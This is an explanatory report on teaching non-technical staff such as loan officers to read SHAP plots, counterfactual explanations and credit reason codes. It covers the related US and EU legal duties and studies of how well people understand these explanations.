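# Teaching non-technical staff to read SHAP plots, counterfactual explanations and reason codes, and whether it changes their decisions

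## What a SHAP plot, a counterfactual and a reason code tell the reader

A predictive model turns recorded facts about a person or a transaction into a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use these scores, but many of their models combine too many inputs in too many ways for anyone to follow the arithmetic by eye. Staff who work with a score therefore often see an explanation next to it. A *feature attribution* shows how much each input raised or lowered one prediction. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which software usually draws as a plot. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have given a different output, such as "approved if the debt were lower". A *reason code* is a short standard phrase that names a main factor behind an adverse decision, such as "length of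 employment" on a letter refusing credit.

Most readers of these explanations are not technical. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, examines six groups who need explanations of financial models and classes most of them as non-technical, although most explanation tools assume a technical user. A loan officer might see an applicant's estimated risk of default, a coloured chart of the inputs that raised or lowered it, and the reasons that will go in the letter if the bank refuses the loan. A fraud analyst works through a queue of flagged payments, each with a score and the few facts that contributed most to it. A compliance officer later checks whether the reasons in the letters match what the model used. A manager in human resources may see a ranked list of job applicants, with a line on what raised or lowered each one's ranking.

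All of them need *explanation literacy*, the ability to say what an explanation shows, what it does not show, and what follows for the case at hand. This is narrower than *AI literacy*, which is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, but someone can know a good deal about AI and still misread a chart. A more direct measure is *objective understanding*, the share of factual questions about a model or an explanation that a person answers correctly, rather than how well they feel they understand it.

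### One loan application

An invented lender's model has only two yes/no inputs, high debt (D) and a missed payment (M). Half of applicants have high debt and half have missed a payment. The two are independent, so a quarter of applicants fall into each row below. The lender refuses anyone with a default risk of 25% or more.

| Applicant has | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10% | approval |
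| missed payment only | 20% | approval |
| high debt only | 30% | refusal |
| both | 60% | refusal |

The applicant on the loan officer's screen has high debt and a missed payment. Every applicant starts at 10%. High debt alone adds 20 points and a missed payment alone adds 10, which would make 40%, but the model gives 60%. The other 20 points come from the combination, and any method that splits the score between the two inputs needs a rule for dividing those 20 points.

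Lloyd Shapley introduced such a rule in 1951 for sharing a team's gains among its players. Each player receives the average amount by which the total rises when they join, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. Several researchers had already applied the rule to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

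In a SHAP calculation, the inputs are the players, and the method reveals them one at a time. Before it reveals any, the best estimate is the model's average output over a reference population, called the *base value*. For the invented lender, that is (10 + 20 + 30 + 60) / 4 = 30%. Half of the applicants with high debt have also missed a payment, so revealing only the high debt raises the estimate to (30 + 60) / 2 = 45%. Revealing only the missed payment would raise it to (20 + 60) / 2 = 40%. With both known, the estimate is 60%.

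| Order | D adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|
| D first, then M | 45 − 30 = 15 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| M first, then D | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

So a *SHAP value* is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the method could reveal the inputs. In symbols, for input i out of n inputs:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with w(S) = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

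S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output you would expect if you knew only the inputs in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so φ for high debt is ½ (45 − 30) + ½ (60 − 40) = 17.5 points.

The base value plus the attributions equals the prediction, an additive rule that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Here, 30 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 60.

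Ten inputs can be ordered in more than three million ways, so software samples the orders or takes shortcuts. One common shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee describe, treats the inputs as independent of one another. The example of the invented lender assumes this independence. In real credit files, debt and payment history are related, so the plotted values are approximations, and the reader cannot tell from the plot how good they are.

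An attribution applies to only one applicant. Someone at the same lender who has high debt but has never missed a payment gets +12.5 points for the debt and −12.5 for the clean payment record, and ends at 30%. The same debt added 17.5 points in the other applicant's file. This applicant's attributions cancel out, but the lender still refuses the application because the base value of 30% is above the 25% refusal line. A SHAP plot measures distance from the average applicant and need not show the refusal line.

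### The same numbers as a bar, waterfall and force plot

A bar plot of the loan case has two bars starting from zero, one 17.5 points long for high debt and one 12.5 points long for the missed payment. It makes it easy to see which input counted for more, but may leave out the base value and the final risk.

In a waterfall plot, each bar begins where the previous one ended. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) notes that if the first bar starts at the average prediction, the last must end at the prediction for the case. The SHAP software package puts the largest contribution at the top and, when there are many inputs, groups the smallest together at the bottom. The reader starts at the bottom. For the loan applicant, the plot starts at 30%, rises to 42.5% with the missed payment, and reaches 60% with high debt. The 42.5% is only a running total, and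 no applicant at this lender has that risk. It is neither the risk of someone who has missed a payment but does not have high debt (20%) nor the estimate for someone known only to have missed a payment (40%).

A force plot shows the contributions of all the inputs in a single strip. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which compared several explanation charts, notes that a force plot carries the same information as a waterfall, with red sections for inputs that raise the output and blue for inputs that lower it. SHAP lays these sections out from the base value. The loan applicant's strip is all red, with 17.5 points for debt and 12.5 for the missed payment, and runs from 30% to 60%. For the applicant with high debt only, a red and a blue section of equal length meet at 30%.

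Red means "higher output", which is bad when the output is default risk and good when it is suitability for a job. SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot* warns that the package plots log-odds by default for a popular type of classifier. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% becomes 0 and anything below 50% becomes negative. On that scale the loan applicant starts at −1.01 and ends at 0.41; high debt adds 0.84 and the missed payment adds 0.57. A loan officer who reads 0.84 as 84%, or as less than one percentage point, is wrong. The starting log-odds of −1.01 correspond to a risk of about 27%, although the average risk is 30%, because the average of several log-odds differs from the log-odds of the average risk. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap,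 in which two equally likely log-odds of 0 and 4 average to 2 but the log-odds of the average probability are only 1.05.

### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions go back largely to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual gives the actual values of some variables and the output that different values would have produced, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and counterfactuals do this without disclosing how the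 model works inside.

Counterfactuals for the loan applicant are easy to find by running the model again with one factor removed. Without the high debt, the risk is 20% and the lender approves the application. Without the missed payment, the risk is 30% and the lender still refuses. The useful explanation is therefore that the lender would have approved the application if the debt had not been high.

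The SHAP plot does not show the effect of clearing the debt. A reader who mistakes the 17.5 points for that effect will subtract them from 60%, get 42.5%, and conclude that the applicant has no chance. The true fall is 40 points. The gap is partly because the attribution starts from an average population in which half the applicants already have high debt. It is also because the 20 points that come from the combination of the two inputs disappear completely when either is removed, while SHAP divides them between the two.

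Even a more skilled reader couldn't tell from the plot whether clearing the debt would reverse the refusal. A second lender's model might give a risk of 0% with neither input, 25% with a missed payment only, 35% with high debt only and 60% with both. The base value is again 30%, and the applicant with both again gets 17.5 for high debt and 12.5 for the missed payment, so the two plots are identical. But at the second lender, clearing the debt leaves a risk of 25%, which is still a refusal. The applicant would have to clear the debt and also have no missed payment to be approved.

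Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) built several cases of this kind in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. In one, three inputs give a score of 22, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. The third input has the largest SHAP value, 10 against 6 for each of the others, but removing it leaves a score of 2, so the decision stands. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is causal, meaning that changing the set changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that changing any smaller part of it would not. At the first lender, high debt meets both conditions. A missed payment is not causal, and the two together are not irreducible, because changing the debt alone changes the decision.

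Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of model, a family of attribution methods that includes SHAP can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the model behaves around a case or what change would help an applicant. The theorem does not establish how often a bank's plots mislead in practice. They favour settling on the question and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which for the loan case means two more runs. In an example in SHAP's documentation, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers a person's predicted chance of a high income. According to the documentation, a waterfall plot of one person cannot show the effect of changing that gain.

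### How a factor becomes a reason

Reason codes are much older than SHAP or counterfactuals in machine learning. They come mainly from US credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusals or to tell applicants that they may ask for them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes phrases from the official sample form, such as "unable to verify income" and "no credit file". A notice usually gives no more than four reasons. The phrases don't show how much each factor mattered, and they may not show in which direction it counted. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

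Both of the loan applicant's inputs raised the risk, so the letter can correctly list both "high debt" and "missed payment" as reasons. But only lowering the debt would reverse the decision, and the letter does not show that. An applicant who reads the list as instructions might keep a perfect payment record for a year and still be refused.

The reasons listed depend on whom the refused applicant is compared with, which the letter leaves out too. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo take the refused applicant and a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and use Shapley's rule to divide the difference in their scores among the inputs. With two inputs, this needs four runs of the model. If the reference applicant has neither problem, high debt accounts for ½ ((30 − 10) + (60 − 20))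 = 30 points and the missed payment for ½ ((20 − 10) + (60 − 30)) = 20, which together make up the gap between 10% and 60%. If the reference applicant was instead narrowly approved at 20% with a missed payment, high debt accounts for all 40 points. The missed payment accounts for none because both applicants have one, so the letter would give only one reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation that resembles credit bureau data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the shortfall when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison group was people who had narrowly passed with a more similar history of delinquency, and who used 27% of their credit on average. The model was the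 same in both comparisons. A compliance officer who finds two different leading reasons for one refusal has therefore not necessarily found an error, and should first ask which comparison group was used for each list.

Reason codes and counterfactuals also have different purposes, as Barocas and colleagues point out. Reason codes express what they call principal reasons, which justify a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant. A counterfactual gives advice on how to get a different result. If a refusal depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, a counterfactual that names an easier change will hide this and give the impression that the applicant controlled the outcome.

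Much of their paper concerns assumptions that both forms rely on to be useful and that lenders seldom state. One is that a person can act to change an input, which is true of debt but not of a missed payment. An action may also change several inputs at once, so someone who changes jobs to raise their income resets their length of employment and may still be denied credit. A second assumption is that dollars and years can be put on one scale, which the lender needs in order to call one change smaller than another. If the lender takes that scale from its own data, a year in the job may equal $5,000 of income at one bank and $10,000 at another. A third is that only the credit decision is at stake, although an applicant who follows advice to stay in a job could miss out on better health insurance elsewhere.

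The last group of assumptions concerns the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who does everything the counterfactual asked may then be judged by a different model. Wachter and colleagues would therefore have the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so an applicant who follows advice to stay longer in a job could stay too long. Real offers also carry an interest rate, so somebody has to decide which loan the counterfactual is about, and Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender could choose the most profitable one. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't count how often each assumption fails in actual lending, but a loan officer can use it as a set of questions to ask before passing a counterfactual on as advice.

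### Causes and errors

These explanations describe the model, but they don't show whether high debt causes people to default. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company that wants subscribers to renew, so they knew every true effect. The SHAP values linked reporting more software bugs to a higher chance of renewal, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made it less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they encountered and reported more bugs, but they still renewed. Larger discounts appeared to lower renewal because sales staff gave them to customers who were already less likely to renew. The simulation shows that a correct SHAP plot of a model that predicts well can differ from the true causal effects, but it can't show how large such differences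 are in a bank's records.

The same may be true of the loan case. Perhaps people who lose their jobs borrow heavily and later default, and the model has no input for job loss. High debt then predicts default without causing it. The counterfactual is still true of the lender's model, so an applicant whose parents pay off the debt will get the loan, but the applicant's chance of default will barely change. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this. Their counterfactuals describe what a decision depended on, and they compare that dependence to the way a person's trust in someone might depend on that person being a Capricorn.

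None of the three forms shows whether the model is right. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the plot will still show 12.5 points for it, the attributions will still add up to 60%, and the letter will still give it as a reason. The attributions add up because of how they are calculated, so they would do so for a bad model too. A loan officer can catch the mistake only by knowing something that is not on the screen, such as what the applicant said in the interview. The plot can, however, direct attention to the input that deserves a check.

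*Placebic explanations* are text or graphics that look like explanations but give no information about the prediction, for example "refused because of the result of our assessment". Experimenters use them as a control condition, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any explanation.

### From the display to a better decision

When a model is wrong, an explanation on the screen improves the decision only if staff look at it and read it correctly, the explanation reveals the error when combined with what they know about the case, and they then override the model. Suppose, with invented rates, that staff look at the explanation in 50% of cases, read it correctly in 60% of those, find that it reveals the error in 30% of those, and override the model in 70% of those. They would then correct about 6 of every 100 model errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063).

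If a very successful training course raised correct reading from 60% to 90%, staff would correct about 9 errors in 100. With perfect reading, they would correct between 10 and 11. If they read no better than before but looked at every explanation, they would correct between 12 and 13. The real rates are unknown and vary from one workplace to another, but multiplying the rates shows why staff can improve greatly on a test of plot reading while their decisions change little. It also shows why no amount of teaching helps with errors that the explanation does not reveal.

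Different kinds of study test different steps. Click logs and eye-tracking recordings show whether people look at an explanation. Comprehension tests consist of factual questions about a plot, so they measure only whether people read it correctly. Online experiments use cases with known answers, some with wrong advice from the model, to test whether an explanation reveals the error and changes the decision. Studies of professionals at their own work cover every step under more realistic conditions, which make it harder to tell which step failed. Trials of training aim to increase the share of people who read explanations correctly, and the better ones also measure decisions.

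Experiments on decisions have to count two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is following the model's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is overriding advice that is right. An explanation can cause this too, for instance when a loan officer sees an unexpected input in the plot and takes it for an error. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Wrongly overriding the model can easily outweigh over-reliance, because a reasonable model is right far more often than it is wrong. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, the untrained staff correct about 6 of them. If the explanations also lead them to override one in a hundred of the 900 correct recommendations, they add 9 errors, and the bank would have done better without the display. With the improved reading rate and the same rate of overriding, the corrections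 would roughly equal the added errors.

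## What laws and regulators ask staff to understand

An organisation that uses model scores may have three separate legal duties: to give reasons to the person a decision affects, to appoint a competent human to oversee the model, and to train its staff. People often confuse these duties, but a bank can meet one and fail another. For example, it may send a refused applicant a faultless letter even if the loan officer who sent it cannot read the plot behind it. None of the laws below requires anyone to show that they understood an explanation.

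| Duty | Law | Who owes it | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | US Regulation B | the lender | now |
| Give reasons | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | the organisation that controls the data processing | now |
| Give reasons | EU AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation that uses the system | probably since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 14 | the developer of the system | from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
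| Human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 26 | the organisation that uses the system | from the same dates |
| Train staff | EU AI Act, Article 4 | both of them | now, in a weaker form since July 2026 |

### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires them to state the principal reasons specifically. A lender that cites only its "internal standards" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score does not meet this requirement.

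The usual maximum of four reasons is only advice. It comes from the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulation sets no number, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary cites no evidence for this.

The rule is much firmer about accuracy. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the letter must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

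Lenders also have some freedom in selecting the reasons. They can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, using the average of either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. The choice of method can change which reason comes first, as in the earlier examples of comparison groups.

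The rules change when a person makes the decision. If a loan officer refuses an application on their own judgement, the reasons must come from the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. If the score falls between the cut-offs for approval and refusal and an officer then refuses, the letter must draw on both the score and the officer's review. Neither rule requires the officer to have read the explanation correctly. An officer who refused because they misread a SHAP plot could still comply by honestly naming the factor they had misread.

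The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. In circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose from the reasons on the official sample form if none of them accurately described the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

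The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the regulation and its commentary in place. A lender that ticks a phrase on the sample form that doesn't fit still breaks the requirement to describe the scored factors accurately. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, which concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. None concerns the reasons for a refusal.

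### The right to an explanation in the EU

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a company must explain under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

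An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given the customer on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. In the court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

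The court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the customer how far her data would have had to change to produce a different result. By the same reasoning, a list of SHAP values in log-odds, with nothing to help her read them, would probably not be enough. The ruling also prevents companies from citing trade secrecy to refuse any explanation at all. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

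The explanation is meant to let people contest decisions, and the Court of Justice reasoned that they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons. But a judge assesses this by looking at the information, and the company does not have to show that any customer understood it. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision in which a loan officer played a real part may fall outside it.

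Article 86 of the AI Act, the general AI law the EU adopted in 2024, covers some of those decisions. It gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when an organisation bases a decision that significantly affects them on a high-risk system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment but not financial fraud detection. A SHAP plot cannot show what role the score played in the loan officer's decision, so the bank needs to learn that from the officer.

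It is less clear when this right began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets the requirements for them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended Act, still includes it. But the right depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, so a refused applicant who relies on it before then may first have to argue that the right exists.

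### Oversight and training

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret its output correctly and override it. This provision comes closest of all these to requiring explanation literacy, but it requires only that the design make correct interpretation possible. A software company could comply by supplying a good display and a clear manual, even if a bank's staff misread the display.

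Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not define competence or require a test. A bank could therefore cite a loan officer's experience and a course certificate as evidence of competence, and a regulator who doubted that the officer could read a plot would have to find their own evidence.

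Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Union moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. It gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason. A system lawfully in use before its date can stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, so some staff may keep working with older models that these articles do not cover. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may also limit Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection, but this power does not extend to Article 26.

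The training duty in Article 4 already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on small companies and reports that a strict duty did not suit every organisation.

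Article 4 requires measures that take account of staff's knowledge and the context in which they use the system, which gives a bank some reason to teach loan officers about the plots on their screens. Still, a bank might comply with a general course that doesn't cover SHAP. Article 26 sets a separate, stricter competence requirement, but only for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, gives more practical advice. It recommends training staff who use a model's output in the basics of machine learning, its limits, and the risks of trusting a model too much or too little. Staff should learn to treat the output as an aid to their judgement, not a replacement for it. The guidance is not a statutory code and sets no pass mark. The ICO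 marked it as under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so an employer should check whether the 2020 text still stands before building a course on it.

### What happens when writers judge their own explanations

Laws that require clear or intelligible explanations leave organisations to judge, at least at first, whether their own explanations are good enough. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025) studied how well technical people make that judgement. The 124 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and most of the class already had some data science experience. Each was assigned about eight hours of work on explanations for a fictional smartphone device that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from a photograph of the retina. Nurses or volunteers would use the device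 to screen patients.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six policies to follow. Three were one sentence long and required plain language and explanations that were "clear, timely, and accessible". The other three added a detailed list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users and evidence that the documentation worked. In each set, one policy gave human dignity as its purpose, one gave effective collaboration between people and AI, and one gave none.

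Almost all participants (98%) supplied a retina image with the influential areas marked, but many did not explain how to read it. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Most participants (80%) said their explanations of individual results were for medical professionals, and many (45%) said they were for patients. The researchers judged about 2% of the solutions clear and accessible to readers without technical training.

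The detailed policies told participants to write clearly, but made no detectable difference to clarity (p = 0.97, meaning that chance alone would nearly always produce differences at least this large). They also listed safeguards against misuse and ways to report problems, and this led more participants to describe them (p = 0.003 for each), although the numbers stayed low. The stated purpose had no significant effect on compliance.

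They were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were accessible, but Abba Omar and colleagues agreed with only two. Nobody offered a readability score, and few recognised that they would need to test the explanation on a user. One participant, whose document was meant for patients, described its language as very plain because it explained what a confusion matrix is (a table of a model's right and wrong answers).

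No nurse or patient read these explanations either. The researchers judged them after interviewing clinicians and patients and attending diabetes conferences, and they acknowledge their expertise may have made them stricter than ordinary users. The students' grades did not depend on which policy they had, and a company facing a fine might try harder. Some students also compared their policies, which could have hidden differences between the groups. Since no group had to test its explanations on readers, the experiment does not show whether such a requirement would have helped. But it gives good reason to doubt a company's statement that its explanations are clear, even when its policy requires plain language and evidence.

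### What an auditor can check

Suppose an auditor opens the invented lender's file on the refused applicant two years later. It contains the applicant's data, the SHAP values, the letter, and a certificate from the loan officer's AI course. If the lender also kept that version of the model, the auditor can rerun it to confirm the 60% risk and check that removing the high debt changes the decision. They can also check that the base value and the attributions add up to the 60%, and that the reasons in the letter match inputs that raised the score. Finally, they can check that the lender sent the letter on time and measure its reading level. Comparing the explanation with the model's result would expose a case like Dun & Bradstreet's, in which the explanation described a creditworthy customer but the assessment found the opposite.

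The file cannot show whether the loan officer looked at the plot, read it correctly, or stated the real reasons for the refusal. For example, the score may have fallen in a grey band, and the officer may have refused because of an old default in the applicant's record, then copied the model's reasons into the letter. That letter would break Regulation B even though it matched the stored explanation. The certificate shows only that the officer took a course, and the copy of the letter doesn't show whether the applicant understood it. To find out more, the lender would have to collect other evidence when the decision is made, such as the officer's reasons in their own words, a log of what they opened, and their answers to factual questions about the plot.

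## Comprehension tests: how well people read the explanations

Researchers measure how well people understand an explanation in three main ways. They can ask factual questions about it, such as which input raised the risk the most. They can describe a new case and ask what the model would predict, to see whether the reader has learned how the model behaves. Or they can ask people to rate their own understanding. A loan officer at the invented lender could answer the factual question from a single SHAP plot. The officer would need to have seen plots for several applicants to predict the risk of someone with high debt and no missed payment, because one plot does not show how the two inputs combine.

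Someone who guesses on questions with three possible answers gets a third of them right on average, so 2 correct answers out of 5 is barely better than chance. If every answer is on the screen, a high score shows only that people can find it. They might still believe, wrongly, that a SHAP plot shows what would happen if the applicant cleared a debt. A test can detect this kind of misreading by including questions that the explanation cannot answer.

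### Why ratings of understanding mislead

People often rate their understanding highly until they see their test results. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked mostly non-technical people to imagine they were private lenders. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to its SHAP value. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 online without one. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test and then saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online group also rated it at the start, before the table showed explanations.

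| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test asked people to predict the model's output for new requests. The moderated group got 2.85 of the 8 questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test did not lower people's ratings of their own understanding in either group, so they did not notice how badly they were doing. The online group's ratings fell significantly only after people saw their results, and ended lower than before anyone had seen an explanation. In the moderated group, having to write an explanation also lowered the ratings. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*,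 in which people think they understand how something complicated works until they have to explain it.

The test was hard because SHAP values explain single predictions, and participants had to work out how the whole model behaved from the examples they had seen. Every group saw explanations before the test, so the study does not show whether the explanations helped. But a survey that ended after people had explored the table would have suggested that the explanations improved understanding, and the same people then answered about a third of the questions correctly.

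Technical training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020), a study cited by Chromik and colleagues, data scientists and machine learning engineers took charts from SHAP and other explanation tools at face value and often failed to use them to find faults in the data or the model.

In the loan surveys of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people who felt that they understood the model better also tended to score better on factual questions. People's ratings of their own understanding can therefore help to identify which members of a team are struggling. They are much less useful for deciding whether an explanation works, because an explanation can raise everyone's ratings without raising their scores, as happened in a study of HR managers described below.

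### Which SHAP plot people read best

Waterfall and force plots carry more information than bar plots, but people do not seem to understand them any better. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three types of plot in two online experiments with 546 people in total. The first recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and the second recruited a similar group. The model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 inputs, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw two of the three types of plot, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about which inputs mattered most, four about whether an input raised or lowered the price, and three about the combined effect of several inputs.

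In the first experiment, with 267 people, participants understood the bar and waterfall plots equally well when they saw them first, even on questions about combined effects, which a waterfall should make easier. They understood the force plot less well and rated it less informative. This difficulty appeared mainly when the force plot came first. People who had already worked with another plot read it about as well as the other plots, so a little practice with a simpler chart may be enough to overcome the difficulty.

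Some of SHAP's design choices are odd. The waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, and the force plot puts the inputs that raise the prediction on the left. Collaris and colleagues reversed both in a second experiment with 279 people, but neither change led to a notable improvement.

The ranking of the plots did not depend on how participants described their visual skills or knowledge of AI, and cognitive skills made only small, inconsistent differences. The researchers had expected people with better skills to benefit more from the complex plots. In the two experiments combined, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the plots slightly more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

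Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar plots. These suit a manager who needs to know which inputs mattered. But a bar plot may leave out the base value and the final prediction, which a compliance officer also needs to check that the contributions add up to the score.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* compared a wider range of charts. The researchers gave each of 438 people, most of them beginners in machine learning or people with no knowledge of it, one of six chart designs. They kept the order and size of the contributions the same across charts so that only the design differed. Each participant looked at seven loan scenarios, in which the model used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input had counted most, and which inputs had pushed towards approval or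 refusal.

| Chart | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME bar chart with the predicted probability and a table of inputs | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles, which show how the prediction changes as one input varies | 23.9 |
| Anchors, if-then rules that fix the prediction | 23.0 |

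LIME is another feature attribution method, which fits a simple model to predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. Readers did far better with the four charts that show the size and direction of each contribution directly than with the two that leave readers to infer them. But the questions were about size and direction, which favoured those four. The ceteris-paribus profiles, which had the second-lowest score, show how the prediction would change if one input changed. None of the questions tested this, but it might make the profiles the most useful of the six charts for a loan officer who has to advise an applicant on what to change.

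The force plot came within one point of the waterfall plot here. These participants had a tutorial on their chart first and only five inputs to read, which may explain why they found it easier than people in the house price experiment did.

### Noticing that a model is unfair

The loan model in these surveys treated men and women differently. The researchers had trained it on census records in which 31% of men but only 11% of women would have qualified for a loan. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model approved one and refused the other. People who used the more comprehensible charts saw more bias in the model, so they trusted it less.

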